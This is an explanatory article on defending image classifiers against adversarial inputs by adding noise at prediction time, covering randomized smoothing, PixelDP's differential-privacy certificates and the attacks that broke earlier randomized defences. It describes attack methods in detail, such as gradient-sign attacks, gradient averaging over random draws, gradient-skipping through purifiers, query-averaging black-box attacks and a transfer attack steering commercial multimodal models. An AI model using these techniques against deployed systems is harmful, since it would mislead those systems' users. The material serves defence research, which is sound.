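# Adding Noise at Prediction Time to Defend Classifiers Against Adversarial Inputs

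## Adversarial inputs and what it means to add noise at prediction time

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to mislead the classifier. One defense is to add random noise at prediction time, either to the input or to an early stage of the computation. The defender runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the class that wins overall. With a suitable kind of noise, the defender can also prove, for an individual input, that no alteration below a certain size would change the result.

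### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. Researchers had found such inputs for spam filters by 2004 and for deep neural networks by 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

The picture that most introductions reproduce comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. To every number in the image they added or subtracted 0.007, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. (The confidence figures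 stand in the caption with which a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the image.)

The damage came from the choice between adding and subtracting. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each number in the image in the direction that increases the network's error, which they called the fast gradient sign method. Their explanation of why it works needs only a linear model. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by a step s in the direction that raises the score increases it by s × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the score rises by 10.5. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to the same effect.

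If the same steps have random signs instead, most of their contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03, roughly 390 times less. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise far larger than the change an attacker needs, and the defence depends on this difference.

Larger and newer models are still vulnerable. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made barely visible changes to images and submitted the altered images to ten commercial models that handle both pictures and text. On average, 77.1% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the model's response matched a scene the attacker had chosen. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made them more vulnerable.

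### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. Write α for the list of changes to the individual inputs. The p-norm of α is

‖α‖p = (|α₁|^p + |α₂|^p + … + |αₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the lp norm is the total absolute change (l1), and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length (l2). As p grows without limit, it becomes the largest single change (l-infinity). Researchers also use l0, the number of input values that changed, which is not strictly a norm.

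If a four-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1 is changed by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), the change has an l0 size of 2, an l1 size of 0.7, an l2 size of 0.5 and an l-infinity size of 0.4. Spreading the same total absolute change evenly over the four pixels keeps l1 at 0.7 but lowers l2 to 0.35 and l-infinity to 0.175, and raises l0 to 4.

Each measure suits a different attacker. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* that a sticker on a road sign is small only in l0, since it can change a few pixels by any amount. A change in lighting alters every pixel a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. Shifting all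 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour image by a single level has an l2 length of about 1.5, yet nobody would notice it. A change can therefore be invisible to people without being small in a given norm, and every guarantee discussed below concerns only its size in a norm.

### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs but knows little or nothing else, and gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks are the easiest because the attacker can compute directly how the error changes with each input value. Without white-box access, an attacker can estimate this from many queries, or craft the example on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Nie and colleagues used the second method,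 optimising their images on freely available image encoders without querying the commercial models during optimisation.

The strictest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. For defences that use randomness, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state the usual assumption that the attacker has white-box access to the model and the clean input, but the defender draws fresh noise for every query after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. The attacker may know everything about how the noise is generated except the values that will be drawn. The defence therefore has no permanent secret that could leak.

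### Robustness measured and robustness proved

Empirical robustness is accuracy against particular attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, trained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, and its error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result puts no bound on the error rate under a better attack, and researchers have often found better attacks. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen published defences by adapting the attack to each.

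A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input, up to a stated size in a stated norm, changes the predicted class, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. The largest size for which the proof holds is the input's certified radius. In the terms Zargarbashi and colleagues use, these certificates are sound but not complete, meaning that every certified prediction is stable but the method may fail to certify some stable predictions.

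A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. A classifier can be provably stable and still label a panda a gibbon. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At radius zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5. An attack limited to perturbations of size 0.5 then fools the model on 12 of the other 30. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%, empirical robustness is 68%, and accuracy under the best possible attack lies somewhere between the two. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, tested on photographs from 1,000 classes, has a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images.

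Besides scoring, certificates can be used to decide which predictions to act on automatically. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest doing so only for predictions that pass the check and handing the rest to a person.

### One noisy run and the average over many

Two classifiers are in play in this defence. The base classifier, f, is the ordinary model that the defender runs on each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give over all the noise that could occur. In the version of Cohen and colleagues the noise z is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every pixel:

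g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest

Lecuyer and colleagues average the class scores of f instead of counting votes, and g returns the class with the highest average.

If f returns "panda" for 80% of noisy copies of a panda image, "gibbon" for 15% and something else for 5%, a single noisy run is wrong one time in five, and a repeat may give a different answer. The smoothed classifier g is defined using random noise, but it is deterministic. It returns "panda" every time because the three percentages depend only on the image and f.

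Those percentages also change slowly as the image changes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an attacker shifts the image by an l2 distance of 0.1. The distributions of noisy copies around the original and altered images overlap so much that the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 8 percentage points. "Panda" therefore keeps at least 72% and "gibbon" gets at most 23%, so g still returns "panda". This proof assumes nothing about the inner workings of f, so it applies to any network of any size. More careful proofs certify larger radii from the same percentages.

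In this example, the noise added to a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical l2 length of about 194, far larger than the attacker's change of 0.1. But the proof depends on the noise along the one direction in which the attacker moved, where its standard deviation is only 0.5.

Nobody can compute the percentages exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from a finite number of runs; Zargarbashi and colleagues give 2,000 per input as a typical figure. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close to call. Because the percentages are estimates, there is a small probability that a certificate is wrong, which the defender can reduce with more runs. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can raise this probability only by submitting the same altered input repeatedly or by gaining control of the source of randomness.

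A quantum classifier's output is random because each run ends in a measurement. Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, define the label as the most probable outcome. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, observe that a finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the outcome probabilities, even without added noise.

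### Noise in training and noise at prediction

The defence is easy to confuse with the long-standing practice of adding noise to training data. Training noise affects what the model learns, but it is not added to the inputs the model later classifies. On its own, it does little against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of random pixel noise in training and got error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on fast gradient sign examples, compared with 89.4% without noise. Because of the cancellation described above, a random change almost never resembles the harmful one, so training on noise barely improves the network's resistance to it.

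Adding noise at prediction time turns the base classifier f into g, and the proof depends only on this noise. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their certificates would remain valid for a network trained without noise, but that in their experience certified accuracy then drops to nearly zero. This happens because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, noisy images at moderately high σ look so unlike natural ones that a network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to classify them correctly. Training on noisy images is therefore a way to make f accurate on the noisy inputs that g will give it.

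### Differential privacy with a pixel as the record

The first proofs for this defence on large networks borrowed their mathematics from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. (PixelDP is the defence that Lecuyer and colleagues built on it.) Let A be a randomised algorithm that takes a database d as input. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of databases d and d′ at distance at most 1 and for every set S of possible outputs,

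P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

A small change in the database can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus an allowance δ. Because d and d′ can swap roles, the bound also limits how far the probability can fall. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome with probability 80% on one database has at least a 72% probability on its neighbour. The standard definition measures distance by the number of records that differ, but other distances, such as p-norms, also work.

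Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that anything computed from the output of A, without using the database again, satisfies the same bound. This is because, for any further computation h, "h(A(d)) falls in T" is the same event as "A(d) falls in the set of outputs that h maps into T", and the definition already covers every set of outputs. A defender can therefore add noise at the input or an early layer of a neural network, and the bound still holds after all the later layers, however complicated they are.

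In machine learning, differential privacy is usually applied to training, with the training set as the database. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) explains that the choice of which databases count as neighbours determines what the algorithm protects. The protected record may be one training example or all the data from one person, which *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends considering when a person contributes many examples. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out a private training method for neural networks, and *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy throughout.

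The defence of predictions keeps the inequality and changes what goes into it.

| | Private training | Noise at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised algorithm | the training procedure | the scoring of one input |
| Database | the training set | the input itself, such as one image |
| Record | one example, or one person's data | one pixel or other feature |
| Output | the trained model | the class scores |
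| What the bound limits | how much the model can reveal about a record | how far an altered input can shift the scores |

When distance is measured with a p-norm, "neighbouring databases" are two versions of an image that differ by at most a set amount in that norm.

Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure does not make the training data private, and that private training does not necessarily produce a model with their robustness property. For example, if a hospital trained a scan classifier on patient records and defended it with noise at prediction time, the noise would protect its diagnoses against small alterations of the scans but would not guarantee privacy for the patients in the training set.

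## Noise without a proof: random layers, random inputs and the attacks that average over them

The earliest noise defences had no certificates. Their designers wanted to disrupt the attacker's calculations. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each input value. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back within the permitted size of change. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, also takes many steps and searches for the smallest change that causes an error. If a network draws new random numbers at every run, each gradient is computed for a single draw, and a perturbation fitted to that draw may fail on the next.

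### Four ways to randomise a network

The simplest design randomises only the image, so the network needs no retraining. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of one image. On ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly without the random layers, it kept 97.3% accuracy with them. C&W examples computed on the plain network fooled it every time, but the randomised version still classified 96.9% of them correctly. Attacking 21 fixed versions of each image at once cut the randomised version's accuracy to 62.9% with C&W and to 32.8% with the fast gradient sign method at its largest step. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 versions "computationally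 impossible". Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), their defence came second of 107 in a 2017 competition.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) introduced Random Self-Ensemble in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. The method adds Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, in both training and prediction, and averages the class probabilities over about ten runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reported 86.1% accuracy under a C&W attack that left an unprotected network below 10%. A network trained without the noise scored about 20% when noise was added at prediction, even with no attack.

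They also argued that the training noise smooths the network. Averaged over small noise ε with variance σ², the loss is approximately

loss without noise + (σ²/2) × (sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise)

because the first-order term averages to zero. Training on noisy inputs therefore penalises sharp curvature. Liu and colleagues went on to read this as a limit on how steeply the loss can change, but that step treats the loss as convex, which the loss of a deep network generally is not.

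Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy is often to choose at random. Their network sets some of its activations (the intermediate values in each layer) to zero at random. It makes r draws with replacement, in which activation j comes up with a probability pⱼ proportional to its absolute size, so that the activation survives with probability

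qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r

The network divides each surviving activation by qⱼ, which keeps the activation's expected value unchanged. With 1,000 activations and 1,000 draws, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time and one three times as large survives 95%. The game-theoretic argument has a gap, because random play helps only if no single move by the opponent does well against most of the options, and one perturbation may well fool most of the pruned networks.

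In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) added Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer and learned the strength of the noise through adversarial training.

### Averaging the gradient

An attacker who knows how the defender generates the noise can generate some too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation of the input x, and f the classifier. The attacker aims at the average output over all t. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

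∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x)))

At every step the attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along the mean. Suppose the gradient at one pixel averages 1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 and has the correct sign 98% of the time. The mean's precision depends on the number of draws and how much they vary, so it makes little difference whether the defender has 12,528 patterns or infinitely many.

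Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Under EOT, the accuracy of random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to 0%, with no input value changed by more than 0.031 (about 8 of the 256 brightness levels), even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times. The accuracy of another defence, which cropped images at random or rebuilt them from patches of clean images, fell from over 60% to 0%.

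They also reported 0% accuracy for activation pruning, but that test was faulty. The original design averages its output over many runs. The copy they tested did not, and it pruned less to compensate, as Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Against a correct copy that averaged 100 runs, the 2018 attack reached its chosen class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then built an attack that runs the network with pruning but computes the gradient as if there were none. It reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which showed that pruning had hidden the original network's weaknesses without removing them.

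Parametric Noise Injection took longer to break. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of unusable gradients, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and this defence showed none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarially trained networks with and without the learned noise. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet images under ten-step PGD, using the version of the defence that learns one noise strength per layer.

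| Network and largest change per value | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise appeared to raise accuracy under attack by up to ten percentage points. But once the attacker averaged over 25 draws of the noise (5 for DeiT-S), the noisy networks did worse than the same networks without noise. The noise did improve accuracy on unaltered images, by almost four points for ResNet-50 at 4/255.

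### What remains is the averaged classifier

*Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the general point in one equation. If T is a random transformation and f an ordinary classifier, then

F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

is deterministic, just like the smoothed classifier g. A defender who averages enough runs is using F, and an attacker who averages enough gradients is attacking F. The randomness then protects nothing by itself, and the defence is as robust as F happens to be. *Stochastic Security* therefore asks evaluators to test F, with enough runs to approximate it well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) draws a similar lesson from a series of broken defences: randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason to include it.

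Too few runs can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly in 70% of runs. A majority vote over many runs is then almost always right, but an attacker who tries 200 times and stops at the first error will almost certainly record a success, even without changing the image. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) raises this problem with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed for deterministic models. Maximising the expected loss is a better attack than looking for an image that the model misclassifies once. In the paper's tests, random transformations gave a network little robustness on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, so results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

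### Why training for the noise weakens the defence

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether attackers had needed EOT. They repeated earlier attacks with a single random draw per step. An earlier attack had used 30,000 gradient computations per image to defeat random resizing and padding, but theirs defeated the defense completely with 200. They argue that an attack with many steps, each using a fresh draw, already averages over the noise across steps, which is enough when the randomness is limited. Averaging over several draws per step helped only against stronger noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1,000 gradient computations, attackers reached a chosen class 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one.

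Stronger noise therefore makes the attack harder, but it also makes the model much less accurate unless the defender trains it to tolerate the noise. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. In their toy problem, the input is a single number x, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0, and the attacker may shift x by up to 1. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The defender may then move the boundary to 1 to suit the noisy data, and then take a majority vote over many draws of the noise. The first two columns below come from the paper's appendix, and the third is the product of those two.

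| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Correct both before and under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, boundary refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Measured by the middle column, as Gao and colleagues measure it, the noise adds 11 points of robustness, which refitting and voting then take away. The last column suggests that there was little to lose. The noise raised the survival rate by making the classifier wrong on many inputs that an attacker could have flipped anyway. (The exact tie at 50% is special to a shift of 1. For smaller shifts the added noise lowers the last column, and for larger ones it raises it.)

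The same pattern appeared in real networks. On Imagenette, Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains random image transformations, using up to six at a time. Training on transformed images brought accuracy back above 90%, and the success rate of the attacks rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attackers could almost never force a chosen class on a network that had not trained on noise, but they succeeded far more often after such training.

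This result need not apply to certified smoothing, even though smoothing also trains the base classifier on noise. In the toy problem, the vote restores the original classifier exactly because there is a single boundary point and the noise is symmetric after refitting. A deep network has curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions, and averaging over noise gives a different classifier, which may be more robust than the original. A certificate measures the robustness of that averaged classifier directly, and Gao and colleagues exempt this use of noise from their criticism.

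### Attackers who can only send queries

Small noise is more useful against a black-box attacker who has to estimate gradients from the model's answers. Let f be a score that the attacker wants to lower. The attacker picks a random direction u and a small step μ, asks for the score at x and at x + μu, and computes

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ × u

If the defender adds Gaussian noise of size ν to every query, the two scores come from images with different noise. When f is close to linear with steepness s, the difference that the attacker wants is typically μ × s, and the error from the two noise draws is typically √2 × ν × s. The ratio of error to signal is √2 × ν/μ. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02, the error is 28 times the signal, and an attacker who relied only on averaging repeated queries would have to repeat each pair 800 times to reduce the error to the size of the signal.

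Noise on this scale reduces accuracy only slightly. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added it to existing networks with one line of code. At a standard deviation of 0.01, for inputs between 0 and 1, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.47%, and at 0.02 it fell to 73.91%. A small CIFAR-10 network lost more, falling from 91.34% to 87.56% at 0.02.

One way attackers can respond is to increase the step size μ, which lowers ν/μ. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that NES, an attack that estimates gradients in this way, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when μ and ν were both 0.01. But if the steps are too large, the estimate becomes inaccurate for other reasons. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

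Attackers can also repeat each query and average the scores. This worked well for the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. With ν = 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images when it queried each candidate image once, 16.2% when it averaged five queries and 12.1% when it averaged ten. On ImageNet, averaging reduced the failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. Under the same limit, averaging made NES slightly less successful on ImageNet because it left fewer queries for attack steps. With ten times as many queries allowed, the NES failure rate fell from 76.2% to 69.1%, and successful attacks used three times as many queries on average.

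Qin and colleagues try to explain why averaging has limited power with a theorem in which the bound on the attacker's error does not shrink to zero, however many answers the attacker averages. But this is an upper bound, so it allows the error to be large without proving that it must be. Byun and colleagues argue instead that the average score under noise need not equal the score without noise. For example, if f(x) = x₁² + … + xₙ² with 150,528 inputs, noise of standard deviation 0.01 turns a score of 0 into an average of 15. They are right, but this difference may not hinder the attacker much, because the attacker has to fool the noisy model and can learn how it behaves from the average.

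When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the averaging for each attack, the gain from noise alone shrank. On a large CIFAR-10 network, noise of 0.02 raised the failure rate of the Square attack from 2% to 11.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images let them use noise of 0.05, and Square then failed 37.8% of the time at 92.4% clean accuracy. Tolerance to noise undid the protection in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but it does not here because the steepness s cancels out of the ratio of error to signal. With an adversarially trained network, the same noise raised the failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

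This protection conflicts with the voting that certificates need because, as Qin and colleagues note, a service that averages many noisy runs before it answers also averages away the noise that disturbs the attacker. The noise also doesn't help against adversarial examples made on another model, which they left out of their tests. A defender who worries only about query attacks could leave the input alone and change the reported scores instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that this never changes the predicted class, whereas noise on the input sometimes does. Because the class stays the same, changing the scores can't mislead an attacker who reads only the predicted class.

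### Purifying the input

Purification adds a repair step before classification. In DiffPure, the defender adds noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to denoise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The same kind of denoiser can be used in a certified defence, whose proof relies on the added Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Security* used a related method, in which a generative model moves the image through many small random steps towards something resembling its training data.

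An attacker who wants the true gradient has to work backwards through all these steps, which takes a lot of memory and time and can produce numbers too large or too small to use. Earlier purifiers had benefited from the same difficulty. PixelDefend, which used another kind of generative model, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system as requiring too much computation. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the purifier but skipped it when computing the gradient, which cut accuracy to 9%. A similar attack on Defense-GAN, which purified images of handwritten digits, succeeded only 45% of the time.

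DiffPure has this difficulty and is also highly random. Gao and colleagues place it in the same family as the earlier purifiers and judge that fully evaluating its robustness would take substantial effort, because it is complex and takes a lot of computation. An attack that uses approximate gradients or few noise draws therefore gives only an upper limit on DiffPure's accuracy under a better attack.

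### Random attention with a bound on steepness

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines internal noise with a limit on how fast the network's output can change. It replaces each convolution layer with three parallel branches. One contains random filters, and all three multiply their outputs by random attention weights between 0 and 1 and add the result back. Every branch is constrained so that changing its input by an l2 distance of r changes its output by at most 2r, whatever the random draw.

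If the same bound holds for the whole network, it gives a certificate. Each class score moves by at most 2r, so the gap Δ between the top two scores shrinks by at most 4r, and the prediction can't change while r is below Δ/4. But bounds normally multiply when layers are stacked, so two layers that each have a bound of 2 guarantee only a bound of 4. The argument for one layer is therefore not enough to show that a whole stack keeps the bound of 2.

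Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 55.6% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, against 52.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They also report gains in empirical robustness of up to about 3.1%, the largest on HAM10000, a set of medical images. Averaging gradients lowered the accuracy of Parametric Noise Injection by more than that, 7.6 points on ResNet-50 at 2/255, so the value of the gain depends on how thoroughly the attacks averaged over the random filters and attention weights.

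## PixelDP: turning a privacy guarantee into a robustness certificate

The uncertified defences had no rule for how much noise to add or where to add it. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied one in PixelDP, which they released in 2018 and published in 2019. They argue that activation pruning and random resizing failed because the noise was too weak compared with the change an attacker could cause at the point where the noise entered the network. They also point out that Random Self-Ensemble adds noise before every convolution layer, although one layer of noise is enough if the defender chooses its strength correctly. PixelDP was the first defence to give certificates for a network of the size used on ImageNet.

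PixelDP adds enough noise to make the class scores differentially private, treating each pixel as a record. The proof first shows that this privacy keeps the average scores stable, then that stable averages keep the label fixed.

### Why the average scores are stable

Let A(x) be the score that the noisy network gives to one class on input x. It changes from run to run but always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose A satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality of differential privacy for any two inputs x and x′ within a set distance of each other. This inequality limits the probabilities of events, whereas the defender needs a limit on the average score. A standard identity connects the two:

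E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt

For example, a score that is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.3 in the other half exceeds t with probability 1 when t is below 0.3, and with probability ½ when t is between 0.3 and 0.9. The integral is 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6, which is the average score.

For every t, "the score exceeds t" is an event, so P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) > t) + δ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

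E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A(x′)] + δ

The same holds with x and x′ swapped. Lecuyer and colleagues call this property "rather obvious but not previously enunciated". It applies only to the average, so individual runs may still vary widely.

The proof works only if scores are bounded. If scores could reach b, the last term would be bδ. If they had no upper limit, an event of probability δ could move the average by any amount. Lecuyer and colleagues at first misstated the lemma for outputs that can be negative. Their correction bounds the positive and negative parts separately, which extends PixelDP to networks that predict a number instead of a class. The error did not affect their results for classifiers.

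### From stable scores to a fixed label

Let k be the class with the highest average score on x, and i any other class. An attacker who moves x to x′ wants to lower the score of k and raise the score of i. The lemma limits both:

E[Aₖ(x′)] ≥ (E[Aₖ(x)] − δ) / e^ε

E[Aᵢ(x′)] ≤ e^ε × E[Aᵢ(x)] + δ

Class k still wins on x′ if the lower limit on its score is above the upper limit on every other score. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting terms turns this into a condition on the unaltered input alone:

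E[Aₖ(x)] > e^(2ε) × E[Aᵢ(x)] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

This is the certificate. One factor of e^ε accounts for the possible fall in the top score, and the other for the possible rise in the runner-up's score. The proof assumes that both changes reach their maximum at once, which a real attacker may not be able to achieve.

The condition is hard to meet. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values Lecuyer and colleagues built their test networks for, the top average score must exceed 7.39 times the runner-up's plus 0.186. A class with an average score of 0.8 passes only if no other class averages above 0.083. With only two classes, the winner must average more than 0.90.

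Because scores stay between 0 and 1, δ can shift an average score by at most δ, and the certificate's condition already counts that shift. The certificate therefore doesn't have the small chance of failure that people often take δ to mean in private data release. This lets a defender use δ values such as 0.05, which would be far too large for a database of personal records.

### How much noise

PixelDP splits the network at the point where the noise enters. Let g be the part before the noise and h the part after it, so that A(x) = h(g(x) + Z), where Z is fresh random noise with mean zero. The strength of Z depends on the sensitivity of g, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input:

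Δ(p,q) = the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖q / ‖x − x′‖p

Here p is the norm that limits the attacker, and q is the norm that suits the noise. Let L be the size of attack for which the designer builds the network. The standard deviation σ of the noise is then

- for Laplace noise, σ = √2 × Δ(p,1) × L / ε, which gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy
- for Gaussian noise, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ(p,2) × L / ε, which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε up to 1

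With a sensitivity of 1, L = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the Laplace rule gives a standard deviation of 0.141 and the Gaussian rule gives 0.254.

The Laplace rule follows from the density of Laplace noise, which at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets the width. Shifting the centre by a distance s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(s/b). When the attacker shifts many coordinates, these factors multiply, so the shifts add up in the exponent to an l1 length of at most Δ(p,1) × L. Setting b = Δ(p,1) × L/ε makes the overall factor at most e^ε. The rule's factor of √2 appears because the standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × b.

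Lecuyer and colleagues leave out the √2 when they restate the rule for computing certified radii. The shorter formula is correct only if its σ means the width b. A defender who used the standard deviation instead would report radii 41% larger than the proof supports.

Gaussian noise requires a nonzero δ because shifting its centre can change the density by an arbitrarily large factor far out in the tail. No finite ε therefore covers every event, and δ allows for the rare outcomes for which ε is too small.

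For a given σ, doubling the attack size L doubles ε. The designer picks L once to set the noise, but the finished network can certify many inputs against attacks smaller than L and a few against somewhat larger ones.

### Where the noise can go

The simplest place to add noise is the image itself. Then g is the identity function, so its sensitivity is 1 for an l1 attacker with Laplace noise and for an l2 attacker with Gaussian noise.

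PixelDP can also add the noise after the first layer, which in most networks is linear, with a weight matrix W. An l1 attacker moves the layer's output the most by putting the whole change on one pixel, and changing one pixel by 1 moves the output by one column of W. The sensitivity is therefore the largest column norm of W, measured in l1 for Laplace noise and in l2 for Gaussian noise. If a pixel feeds two neurons with weights 0.6 and 0.8, changing it by 1 moves the output by 1.4 in l1 and by 1.0 in l2. For an l2 attacker and Gaussian noise, the sensitivity is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. A convolution is also linear, so the same analysis applies.

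Noise can in principle be added deeper in the network, because the sensitivity of two consecutive layers is at most the product of their sensitivities. But this bound can be far too high. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse, together they double both coordinates and have a sensitivity of 2, but the product rule gives 4. The gap tends to widen with every layer. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs, does not seem to allow such bounds at all. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early, since post-processing preserves the guarantee through the remaining layers.

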